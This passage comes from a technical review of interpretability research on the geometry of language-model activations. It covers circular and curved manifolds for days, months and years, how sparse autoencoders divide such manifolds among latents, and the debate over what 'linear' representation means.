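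A mixture with 8,000 components divides any data into up to 8,000 regions, even one continuous cloud, so the regions are not evidence of gaps between them. Shafran and colleagues used a language model to compare 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours. In these comparisons, 61% of the regions shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three. They conclude that a broad concept such as emotions extends over several adjacent regions. Neighbouring regions would also share themes if the mixture had cut a continuous cloud into pieces.

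They report that the regions are much easier to interpret than the latents of standard autoencoders. They split each activation vector into parts and measured what share of the parts' total length came from interpretable ones. The share was 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for the autoencoders. However, a mixture's decomposition has only two parts, the centre and the displacement from it, while an autoencoder's has many. The criteria also differed. People judged the displacement by whether a token's neighbours within the region shared a concept, whereas a language model judged each latent by whether its published description fitted the context. The centre also includes any component that all activation vectors share, which lengthens a part labelled interpretable.

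Interventions provide stronger evidence. One benchmark tests how well a method can locate the part of an activation vector that determines an answer, such as the continent of a place. It changes that part and checks the output. On Gemma, the mixture scored 85.7% for continents, compared with 71.7% for a standard autoencoder and 84.2% for the best supervised method. Using only the centres left the score at 86%, but on a multiple-choice task that depends on the position of the correct option, it lowered the score from 80% to 39%. Knowing the region is therefore enough for some information, such as the continent, but other information depends on where the activation lies within the region.

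Shafran and colleagues also steered the generated text by moving activation vectors towards the centres. On Gemma, the median score was roughly twice that from adding an autoencoder's directions. On Llama, it was about a third higher, except at one layer. But prompting the model did better than the centres, as did a single direction trained on labelled examples, so the success of the centres does not rule out directions.

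### An independent comparison

In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of representing concepts that have many members, such as animals, countries and days of the week. They drew points at random from each representation, moved a model's activation vectors towards those points, and had a language model judge the generated text. The overall score, from 0 to 2, combines how clearly the concept appears, how fluent the text is, how well it follows the instruction, and how many different members of the concept appear.

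On Gemma-3-1B, averaged over six concepts, the Gaussian regions scored 1.40. The two single-direction methods scored 1.04 and 0.68, and a set of autoencoder directions scored 0.99. Subspaces centred on the concept's average activation vector scored highest, from 1.54 to 1.59. Points scattered equally in all directions around that average scored 1.39. Appapogu and colleagues regard this as indirect support for the view that concepts are prototypes, because the centre seemed to matter at least as much as the directions around it.

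They add that the scattered points did much worse on the other three models, where the directions evidently mattered more. A centre could also help for a simpler reason. Representations without one are centred on the origin, where activation vectors may rarely lie, so moving a vector towards the origin could damage the text regardless of the concept. A useful control would keep the directions but centre them on the average activation vector of unrelated text. If that worked nearly as well, the benefit would come from staying among typical activation vectors, not from a prototype.

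The Gaussian regions also failed badly on days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 0.32, compared with 1.40 for autoencoder directions and at least 1.75 for the centred subspaces. The benchmark selects one region per concept, so the days may have been spread over several regions, as the neighbour results of Shafran and colleagues suggest. The comparison also favours the subspaces because they were trained on examples of each concept, while the regions were learned from general text.

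### Clusters of dictionary directions

All these clusters consist of activation vectors. The atoms of a dictionary can also cluster, which is a different finding. Ten atoms that point in nearly the same direction form a tight cluster, but the activations they describe may form one continuous arm that the autoencoder has split among ten latents. The three groups of activations at (0.8, 0, 0), (0, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 0.8) are well separated, but their atoms are perpendicular and do not cluster.

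In *The Geometry of Concepts*, an early study of how latents are arranged, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) described small "crystals", in which four directions form a parallelogram, as with "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". At a larger scale they found "lobes", such as a region where latents for mathematics and code lie together. Latents that tended to be active in the same text were closer together than chance would predict.

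In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how often two latents were active together and how similar their atoms were. It was 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. They also looked for groups of latents that are active together by comparing the real co-activation table with one from random codes of the same sparsity and with a shuffled version of itself. The real table fell between the two and showed no clear division into groups. However, atoms did cluster by use. Those most important for finding the outlines of objects pointed in more similar directions than random sets of atoms did, even though the objects were as different as animals and towers.

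## Curved manifolds that no single direction describes

A circle can represent the order of the days of the week, with Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday, and Sunday leading back to Monday. Separate clusters for each day would show which day a token stands for, but not this order. The circle's intrinsic dimension is one, because a single number, the angle, gives a position on it. Its ambient dimension is two, because it needs a plane to fit in.

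Suppose the seven days lie at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). On the horizontal axis, Monday is at 1, Tuesday and Sunday are at 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday at −0.22, and Thursday and Friday at −0.90. Tilting the axis slightly towards Tuesday separates the pairs, but the order is then Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. Every other axis also puts the days out of order, because a point's projection rises and then falls as the point goes once around the circle. Two perpendicular projections together determine the angle.

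### When two dimensions belong to one concept

Some concepts that occupy a plane are just pairs of simpler concepts. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a way to tell the difference. They define a feature as a function that assigns a point in a space of some dimension to each input in a subset of all inputs. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that satisfy at least one of these conditions:

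- The feature is separable, meaning that a and b are statistically independent: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- The feature is a mixture, meaning that a share w of the inputs has b = 0 and the other inputs lie elsewhere: p(a, b) = w p(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)p(a, b), where δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it either separable or a mixture. Engels and colleagues suggest latitude and longitude as an example of a separable feature, and dog breeds, with one axis per breed, as an example of a mixture. A Gaussian distribution is always separable, because rotating the axes to line up with it makes its coordinates independent.

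A continuous circle is irreducible. Its two coordinates depend on each other, however the circle is rotated. On a unit circle, for example, the vertical coordinate must be 0 when the horizontal one is 1, but 1 or −1 when the horizontal one is 0. The circle also can't be a mixture, because a straight line meets it in at most two points.

Real activation vectors rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero when they are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points f that fit inside a thin band:

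|v·f + c| < ε √(average of (v·f + c)²)

An optimisation procedure searches for the direction v and offset c that define the band containing the most points, with ε = 0.1. If half the points lie on one axis and half on a perpendicular one, a band along either axis contains at least half of them. For points spread evenly around a circle, the best band contains only about 22%. An irreducible feature therefore has a low mixture index, and it also has a high separability index.

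Seven isolated points on a circle are a harder case. A line through any two of them misses the other five, so they are reducible under the formula for a mixture, with a mixture index of 2/7, or 29%. The argument that the days form a circle is therefore stronger if the language model can also represent times between one day and the next.

### How Engels and colleagues found the circles

A standard autoencoder has no latent for a whole circle, so Engels and colleagues looked for groups of atoms. If only two atoms spanned the circle's plane, both would have to be active at most points on the circle, which the sparsity penalty discourages. They therefore expected training to produce many atoms in the plane, some of which point in similar directions. They linked atoms whose cosine similarity exceeded a threshold and treated each connected set as a cluster. They also tried spectral clustering,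 which divides a network of links into groups. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activation vectors from its atoms alone and applied principal component analysis to the result.

Engels and colleagues used published autoencoders for every layer of GPT-2 small and trained their own for layers 8, 16 and 24 of Mistral 7B. They found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in circular order in GPT-2, and the days and months in Mistral. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first followed the strength of the activation. Since the circles grow with that strength, they consider a cone a better description of the overall shape.

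Engels and colleagues picked out the GPT-2 circles by eye before scoring all 1,000 clusters. When they ranked the clusters by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index, the days of the week came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Another way of combining the scores put the months 105th. The scores can help narrow a search, but many clusters that no one has interpreted score as well as the known circles. The researchers could not tell whether they had failed to understand those clusters, whether most multi-dimensional features need more than two dimensions, or whether there are few such features to find.

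### Day and month arithmetic

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them 49 problems about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months, such as "Four months from January is". The bottom row of the table shows the expected score for guessing at random among the seven days or twelve months.

| Model | Days correct | Months correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
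| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Guessing | 7 of 49 | 12 of 144 |

GPT-2 performs at chance even though it has both circles, so a circle in the activation vectors does not imply that the model can do arithmetic with it. The other two models can do the task, but they fail when the same problems appear as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

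The researchers then edited the activation vectors of Llama and Mistral at the token for the starting day or month. They took the five directions along which these vectors varied most and fitted a linear map from them to a circle. To change Monday to Thursday, for example, they replaced Monday's position on the circle with Thursday's and set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this edit affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about Thursday. The effect weakened around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

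This shows that the fitted plane contains enough information to determine the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the days form a circle. With only seven points in five dimensions, a linear map has a lot of freedom to fit them to one. If the days had no special arrangement, a linear map from five of the six dimensions they span could still account for about five-sixths of the variation in their positions on a circle.

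Engels and colleagues addressed this problem by repeating the edit in Mistral with the plane they had found by clustering atoms. A plane leaves a linear map very little freedom, so the days must already be in roughly circular order for the fit to work. They measured the average difference between the model's scores for the original answer and for the intended new one, so a negative number means the edit succeeded. At layer 8, its own layer, the autoencoder's plane was slightly less effective than the map fitted to five dimensions, scoring −2.01 compared with −2.58. But it was much more robust when they applied both to layer 6 without refitting, scoring −2.32 compared with 0.03 for the other map.

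The researchers also moved Mistral's layer 5 activation vector to a grid of positions inside and outside the circle. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle, as we would expect if the angle encodes the day. They then plotted phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" at layer 30. The early phrase lay closer to Sunday and the late one closer to Tuesday, so the model represents positions between the seven days.

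None of this shows that the models add durations by rotating around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht et al., 2026) argues that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

### Rings, triangles and intermediate concepts

Quadratic latents have produced further candidates, although nobody has yet tested them by intervention. Dooms and Gauderis found one latent that arranges the first digits of years in a circle and another that arranges different senses of "new" in a triangle. Both shapes are off-centre, possibly because the tokens in each plot share a component.

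They describe both plots as "smooth quadratic surfaces", but that does not seem to fit the triangle, which is flat and has corners. The triangle can be irreducible despite being flat, provided tokens fill it. Near a corner, one coordinate limits the values the other can take, and no rotation makes them independent. If the tokens lay only at the corners, they would form three clusters.

Dooms and colleagues describe another pattern, interpolation, in which a concept lies smoothly between others. In latent 2753, instances of "drug" lie between common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol. Latent 384 responds to "de" in names such as "Catherine de Medici". These instances lie between "of" in names such as "Joan of Arc" and uses of "de" outside names.

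Interpolation does not require curvature either. Suppose one direction stands for a word that links the parts of a name, and a perpendicular direction stands for the token "de". Then "of" in a name is at (1, 0), an unrelated "de" is at (0, 1), and "de" in a name is at (1, 1). The last point is halfway between the other two in angle, 45 degrees from each, but it is just the sum of two ordinary concepts. To show that latent 384 contains more than such a sum, we would need intermediate cases that trace a curve, or an edit whose effect the two directions could not explain.

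### Why a sequence might bend

Time and temperature each need only one coordinate, but a model can represent such a quantity as a curve that bends through several dimensions. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) reports curves of this kind for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, and for colours and dates in an OpenAI model that turns texts into vectors. Engels and colleagues had plotted Mistral's day and month circles from above, and the paper's three-dimensional plots show that the circles also weave up and down.

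Some of the bending arises because Modell and colleagues scaled the vectors to length 1, which turns a straight segment into an arc unless the segment lies on a line through the origin. But each such arc fits in a plane, so the scaling does not explain curves that span more than two dimensions.

Modell and colleagues suggest that representing a concept as a curve makes it more useful to later layers, which begin by taking weighted sums. Let z be a temperature from 0 (cold) to 1 (hot). If the model stores only z, a weighted sum can rise or fall with temperature, but it cannot peak at lukewarm. Storing the point (z, z²), which lies on a parabola, makes this possible, because the weighted sum 4z − 4z² is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle. More complicated functions of temperature need more dimensions. In their construction, a unit vector needs p + 2 dimensions for weighted sums to produce every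 polynomial of degree p.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on usefulness. They start with word embeddings, which training derives entirely from how often words occur near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate probabilities. Training approximates a table with the entries

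Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

An entry is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance would predict. When the vectors have enough dimensions, their dot products reproduce the table. (This assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, a condition that the researchers later relax.)

The crucial observation is that the entry for two months depends mainly on how far apart they are. January and March, for example, have about the same entry as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. An invented table for the four seasons shows how it produces a circle. Suppose the entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. These vectors have exactly those dot products:

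| Season | Vector |
| --- | --- |
| Spring | (0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| Summer | (0.71, 0, 0.71) |
| Autumn | (0.71, −0.71, 0) |
| Winter | (0.71, 0, −0.71) |

The first coordinate is the same for every season, and the other two place the seasons around a circle in the right order. Any other set of vectors with the same dot products differs from this one only by rotations and reflections.

For evenly spaced points on a cycle, Karkada and colleagues prove that the coordinates come in pairs, cos(πnx) and sin(πnx), where x runs from −1 to 1 over one cycle and n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. They found that the table's entries for months fall off roughly exponentially with separation. With σ as the scale of that decline, the size of the nth pair is proportional to

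aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + π²n²σ²))

The pair with n = 1 is a plain circle. Later pairs go round two, three or more times per cycle and add ripples. When σ is large, the sizes of these later pairs are close to a half, a third and so on of the first pair's size. In this model, the plain circle can account for at most about 63% of the variance among twelve months. A plot of the two largest components therefore shows a circle, and a third component makes it wavy, as Modell and colleagues observed. Historical years do not wrap around, so the theory predicts an open loop with ripples for them.

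These predictions closely matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of a large language model. To test how robust the circle was, the researchers removed the entries for pairs of months from a table of 25,000 words. The resulting 1,000-dimensional embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the correct order, though the researchers left "May" out of the plot. Other seasonal words carry the same information, since "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

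The statistical explanation can account for curves in word embeddings, which have no later layers that could use them. It also fits GPT-2, which has circles but fails at calendar arithmetic. The two explanations are compatible, because a model could acquire a curve from the statistics of text and then learn to use it. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover the effect of context. For example, in a language model, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer if the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

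### Distances along the curve

If a concept lies on a curve, the distance along the curve may say how different two of its values are. Modell and colleagues derive such a relationship from two assumptions. One is that the values of a concept and the points on its manifold correspond one to one, without jumps. The other is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity between their vectors depends only on the squared distance d² between the values:

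cosine similarity = g(d²), with g′(0) < 0

Two vectors u and v of length 1 satisfy ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity). For a small distance d, the cosine similarity is approximately 1 + g′(0)d², which gives

‖u − v‖ ≈ √(−2g′(0)) × d

Each small change in the concept therefore corresponds to a step of proportional length on the manifold. The same proportion holds for whole paths, since they are sums of small steps, so the length of the shortest path along the manifold between two values of the concept is proportional to the distance between those values.

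If dates lay on a circle of radius 1, for example, each day would cover 0.0172 units of the circumference. The distance along the circle from 1 January would be 1.55 units to 1 April and 3.12 units to 1 July, about twice as far for about twice as many days. The straight-line distances would be 1.40 and 2.00 units, so straight-line distance understates long gaps.

Modell and colleagues tested this by linking each vector to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest route through the links. For dates, the correlation between route length and calendar distance was 0.97. The evidence for colours was weaker. Years came out in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart. When they replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, the correlation was 0.99. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6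 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910.

The logarithmic scale is plausible, but the researchers chose it after the ordinary one failed, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. They also had to reduce the colour and date vectors to a few principal components, even though the remaining components often had clear structure. A single false link between distant parts of a curve can also create a shortcut that distorts many of the measured routes.

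The uneven spacing of years in GPT-2's activations also complicates the theory of Karkada and colleagues, which assumes that the statistics of two years depend only on the number of years between them. The spacing suggests that this symmetry holds less well there, or holds on a different scale.

### Steering along a manifold

If a concept lies on a curved manifold, the path along which researchers steer an activation vector matters as well as the endpoint. Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, where no day lies, while the path along the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

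Bhalla and colleagues plotted layer 19 activations from Llama 3.1 8B for template sentences about ages, temperatures, days and colours. Colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness as the other coordinate. They then moved activation vectors between the average positions of neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly as the vectors moved, including when the model had to name the colour for a numerical code or describe a temperature in words. They conclude that the manifolds influence the model's behaviour.

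The positions clearly affect the model's output, but a smooth change between neighbouring values is weak evidence of curvature. If Wednesday and Thursday were unrelated directions, gradually replacing one with the other could also shift the probabilities smoothly. A better test compares a straight path with a curved one between distant values.

Sarfati and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random whole numbers and found that its estimates of their average and spread each lay along a curve. Steering in a straight line from one average to another also made the model's predictions more spread out, a side effect that could be predicted from the curve but not from the straight direction. Steering along the curve changed the average and kept the spread nearly the same, at least within a certain range.

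In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee and colleagues studied a more practical task, in which a model has to count characters to know when to start a new line. Karkada and colleagues cite it as an example of a model using a manifold to make such a decision, and explain the ripples in the manifold's curve as higher-frequency components of the same kind as those for months.

### The dispute over "linear"

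Researchers disagree about whether these results contradict the linear representation hypothesis, largely because they mean different things by "linear". Engels and colleagues split the hypothesis into the claim that every concept lies along a line and the claim that an activation vector is a sparse sum of concepts. They reject only the first. They call their circles linear because each lies in a flat space of few dimensions, but also non-linear because that space has more than one dimension. This distinction emerged from a debate over an early version of their paper. Chris Olah contributed a note to that debate in July 2024.

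Modell and colleagues write the broader version of the hypothesis as

x = ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂ + …

Here ρ is the strength of a concept, and v is a unit vector that can vary within the concept's subspace. In the standard hypothesis, v is fixed. In both versions, concepts add together and a stronger concept gives a longer vector. By this definition of "linear", a circle of days is linear if a stronger "Monday" lies further out in the same direction, as the cone in GPT-2 suggests.

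Bhalla and colleagues use a similar formula, which they call an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = m₁ + m₂ + …

Each m is a point on a different manifold, and only a few manifolds contribute to any one activation vector. Each manifold lies in a flat subspace, which need not pass through the origin. Superposition occurs when the dimensions of these subspaces add up to more than the dimension of the whole space. For example, 500 concepts with three dimensions each would need 1,500 dimensions without overlap, more than the 1,024 available in the Qwen models. The formula has no separate term for strength, so strength must be a coordinate of the manifold. Strictly, the definition excludes the rays of the standard hypothesis, because it requires manifolds of limited extent and rays are infinite. Bhalla and colleagues use the definition as a model to reason with and do not claim that networks satisfy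 it.

Although the two formulas are so similar, Bhalla and colleagues place curved manifolds outside the linear hypothesis. Their reason is that distances between points on a manifold have meaning, while the hypothesis mainly concerns directions. Dooms and colleagues likewise see their quadratic latents as a challenge to the standard version. The disagreement is easier to assess if we separate three meanings of "linear":

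| Meaning | Relevant evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Each concept has one fixed direction | The circles contradict this if the day of the week is a single concept |
| A weighted sum recovers the value of a concept | This works approximately for years, but one sum cannot recover the order of the days |
| Concepts add, and strength scales their vectors | A curve for one concept is compatible with this and does not test it |

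Fixed directions could describe even the circles if we treated the seven days as seven concepts. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues arranged five unrelated concepts in a pentagon, and a plot of one point per concept would look much like a ring of days. The days differ in that their order has a meaning, "very late on Monday" falls between two of them, and the model's answer follows the angle. Seven separate directions would not explain these facts.

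A successful linear probe is poor evidence that a concept has a single direction. Karkada and colleagues found that a weighted sum of a few principal components gives the approximate year, even though the years lie on a rippled curve. According to their theory, the squared error roughly halves each time the number of components doubles.

Testing whether concepts add requires activation vectors that contain more than one concept. Sarfati and colleagues tried to rebuild the vector for every combination of average and spread by adding a position on one curve to a position on the other. The sums were accurate near the combination where the two curves met and less accurate further away. If the average and the spread are separate concepts, this counts against addition. If they are two coordinates of one concept, their joint manifold can have any shape under the hypothesis, so the experiment doesn't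 test addition.

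## How ordinary sparse autoencoders divide a manifold among many latents

A circle needs two dimensions, but each latent in an ordinary sparse autoencoder has only one direction, so it takes several latents to represent the circle. Each may cover a separate arc, or a few may jointly represent the whole circle. Which of these happens depends on the sparsity penalty, the encoder and the data.

### Latents on a circle

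In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU autoencoders with four, eight and 24 latents to reconstruct points on a circle of radius 1. Each latent fires on one arc of the circle, and the arcs get shorter as the number of latents grows.

Four latents are enough to reconstruct a unit circle perfectly, with atoms pointing right, up, left and down. Each axis needs two latents because activations cannot be negative. Adding more latents still lowers the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the activations. For example, the point halfway between "right" and "up" is (0.71, 0.71), so its two activations add up to 1.41. If the dictionary had an atom pointing straight at it, a single activation of 1 would be enough.

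For n evenly spaced atoms, with each point rebuilt from its two nearest neighbours, the activations add up on average to

tan(π/n) / (π/n)

| Latents | Arc on which each is active | Average sum of activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 180 degrees | 1.27 |
| 8 | 90 degrees | 1.05 |
| 24 | 30 degrees | 1.01 |

The sum cannot fall below 1, the length of the vector, so each additional latent reduces it by less. A ReLU encoder also cannot produce these codes exactly when there are more than four latents, so a trained autoencoder gains less than the figures in the table. Michaud and colleagues describe the reduction in loss as slight, but it continued for dozens of latents.

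Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove a general version of this in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. Suppose a dictionary has perpendicular atoms that span a concept's subspace, and the concept's activation vectors are spread evenly over a sphere in that subspace. Adding any other direction from the subspace then lowers the expected loss, provided the penalty on the sum of activations is not too strong. The proof assumes that the best code is computed separately for each vector. It does not cover TopK, which does not penalize the sum of activations.

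### Common manifolds and rare concepts

An autoencoder has a limited number of latents, so a latent used to shorten the arcs on a common circle can't be used for a rare concept. Suppose a circle is present on 10% of tokens, and the penalty strength λ is 0.1. By the figures in the table, going from four latents to eight lowers the average loss by about 0.00055 per added latent. A latent for a concept that is either present or absent lowers the loss from 1 to 0.1 on the tokens where the concept occurs. On average, each of the four added circle latents therefore lowers the loss more than a latent for any concept rarer than about one token in 1,650. For the latents added in going from eight to 24, the threshold is about one token in 29,000.

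Michaud and colleagues turned this competition into a scaling model, which they adapted from earlier work on how neural networks allocate capacity. The model treats training as a choice of how many latents nᵢ to give each concept, so as to minimise

p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + …

where pᵢ is the share of tokens on which the i-th most common concept occurs, and L(n) is the loss on that concept with n latents. They assume that frequency falls as i^−(1+α) and that loss falls as n^−β. A large α means that concepts quickly become rare further down the list, and a small β means that a manifold's loss declines slowly as it gets more latents.

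The best allocation gives the i-th concept a number of latents proportional to i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β). If β is greater than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the size of the autoencoder. If β is smaller than α, the most common concepts keep a fixed share of the latents however large the autoencoder is. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the most common concept takes about a third of all latents, and an autoencoder ten times as large finds only about five times as many concepts. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case where only the most common concept was a manifold. With β far below α, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts.

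They do not know which case applies to real models. To estimate α, they measured how quickly latents' firing rates fall with rank in Gemma Scope, a published set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. The slopes were −0.57 and −0.74, which they read as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the slope is −(1 + α), so these figures would make α negative, which is outside the range the model assumes and would point towards the harmless case. Firing rates are also a poor guide to how often concepts occur, since a hundred latents that divide one common manifold would look like a hundred rarer concepts.

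The estimate of β depends on the shape of the manifold. On hollow spheres that need six to eight dimensions, the loss kept falling as the number of latents grew to at least 10,000, with β around 0.05. When the distance from the origin varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument that manifolds do not cause a pile-up, because the strength of a concept also varies in real models. For example, the circles that Engels and colleagues found grow with activation strength.

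A ReLU latent's flat boundary can explain the difference. Suppose a latent fires when the input's projection onto its direction exceeds 0.71. It covers an arc of 90 degrees at radius 1 and about 139 degrees at radius 2, but never fires at radius 0.5. No single threshold gives the same short arc at every radius. With a threshold of zero, the arc is 180 degrees at every radius, and four latents are enough.

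Sparse autoencoders trained on real models show little sign of dividing a manifold finely among many latents. If 24 atoms were evenly spaced around a circle, each would have a cosine similarity of 0.97 with its nearest neighbour. Michaud and colleagues looked for such close neighbours in several Gemma Scope dictionaries and found at most 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour above that similarity. When they examined those latents in one dictionary, each one's nearest neighbour was a latent that never fired. In an autoencoder for the image model Inception-v1, a substantial fraction of latents had very close neighbours, but these could be duplicates.

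### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which latents can share a manifold.

In subspace capture, the same small group of latents fires across the whole manifold, and their activations serve as coordinates. The group can have at most as many latents as the manifold's ambient dimension, and its atoms alone must reconstruct every point to within a chosen error.

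In tiling, each latent responds to its own stretch of the manifold, so different latents activate in turn along it. Bhalla and colleagues compare these latents to place cells in the brain, each of which fires when an animal is in a particular spot. They call tiling with little overlap between stretches "shattering". The number of latents then depends on the manifold's size rather than its dimension.

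In dilution, several latents fire at each point, the set of active latents changes gradually along the manifold, and no compact group accounts for all of it. Bhalla and colleagues regard this as the worst case for interpretation because the latents have no clear organisation. Reconstruction can be equally good in all three cases, so a low reconstruction error does not show which one has occurred.

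They also prove when capture should happen. For a manifold with ambient dimension n, the theorem has three conditions:

- Exactly n atoms in the dictionary span the flat subspace that contains the manifold.
- No two atoms in the dictionary overlap too much: the size of every cosine similarity must be below 1/(2n − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle.
- The reconstruction error on the manifold is small.

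An idealised search for sparse codes will then capture the manifold, with an error of about the same order as the reconstruction error.

The search replaces the trained encoder, which may choose worse codes. It also allows negative weights, whereas ordinary latents have only non-negative activations. With non-negative weights, two atoms reach only the wedge between them, so an ordinary autoencoder needs at least three atoms in the plane to cover a circle centred on the origin. But among any three directions in a plane, at least two have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 in absolute value. This breaks the second condition, so the theorem cannot explain how an ordinary autoencoder would capture such a circle. This problem does not arise if the circle lies far enough to one side of the origin, because non-negative combinations of three perpendicular atoms can then reach all of it.

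### A test with known manifolds

To see when each case arises, Bhalla and colleagues generated data from 48 manifolds: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They placed each manifold at a random orientation in 128-dimensional space and scaled all of them to the same average size. Each data point was the sum of points from a few manifolds (four in the evaluation data). They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 atoms on this data, allowing between 3 and 25 active latents per data point.

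The researchers knew each manifold's true contribution, so they could directly measure how well the atoms captured it. For each manifold, they chose one atom at a time, picking those whose directions best explained its contribution, and switched off all the others. The score was the share of the manifold's variance that the chosen atoms reconstructed when the number of atoms was close to the manifold's ambient dimension.

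The score was highest with about four active latents and fell with fewer or more. Bhalla and colleagues describe shattering when K, the number of active latents, is low, then capture as K rises, and finally dilution when K is high and many redundant latents fire at each point.

The autoencoder cannot have captured the manifolds completely at K = 4, where it scored best. The eight shapes have an average ambient dimension of about 2.6, so a sum of four needs around ten active latents, but K = 4 allows only one for each manifold. When the researchers later grouped latents by how they fire together, the groups matched the manifolds best at K between about 8 and 16, which is closer to the number needed for complete capture. The peak at K = 4 may therefore reflect a good compromise on the score rather than the learning of compact groups.

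The test was also less crowded than a language model is likely to be. If a line segment counts as one dimension, the 48 manifolds need 126 dimensions in total, and 128 were available. They could therefore have fit without superposition, but their random orientations made the subspaces overlap.

### What happens in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues repeated the measurement on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five types of autoencoder on 500 million tokens: standard, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents over a batch, and Matryoshka requires smaller parts of the dictionary to also reconstruct the input on their own. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms. For the main analysis, they kept only autoencoders that accounted for more than 85% of the variance. The nine test concepts included temperature, age, colours, days and years.

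When Bhalla and colleagues allowed more latents, the variance explained rose, levelling off only when the number of latents was well above the manifolds' ambient dimension. A few principal components described the same activation vectors well, so the extra latents were not simply capturing extra dimensions. The researchers conclude that current autoencoders dilute manifolds across many latents. Their result is an average over concepts and architectures, so it could hide a concept that one type of autoencoder captures with few latents.

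Individual latents still make sense over the part of the manifold where they fire. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's plain-language account of its study, gives two examples from the temperature manifold. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end, and one for extreme heat fires at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but neither shows that the two latents belong to a single scale.

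The latents for years divide their manifold less simply. In most of the autoencoders, some latents follow the last digit and others follow the decade. The last-digit latents fire at ten-year intervals in the sequence, so each is active on many separate stretches of it. Several latents of both kinds can together identify a year, as the digits of a written year do.

This pattern may reflect how years are tokenized more than how the model represents time. Llama 3 splits numbers into groups of up to three digits from the left, so "1987" becomes "198" and "7". The experiment used the activation vector at the last token, which for a four-digit year is the final digit. A latent that fires every ten years could therefore be a detector for the token "7" in this context. Testing years written as words, or using the activation at a later token, would help separate the two explanations.

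For the days of the week, the boundaries between latents had the shapes expected from each encoder, with wedges for TopK and flat cuts for the standard type. Different autoencoders learned different individual latents, but their activations matched closely when Bhalla and colleagues compared them only on the points of a particular manifold. The division into latents is therefore less stable than the structure it represents.

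### Finding the groups afterwards

When a manifold is spread over many latents, researchers have to work out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues linked latents whose decoder vectors point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents fire together and which tend not to, using an Ising model, a statistical model that physicists devised for magnets. Their procedure has four steps.

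The first step is to reduce each activation to a sign, sᵢ, which is +1 if latent i is active on a token and −1 if it is not.

They then fit a probability distribution to these signs:

p(s) ∝ exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + sum of hᵢsᵢ over all latents)

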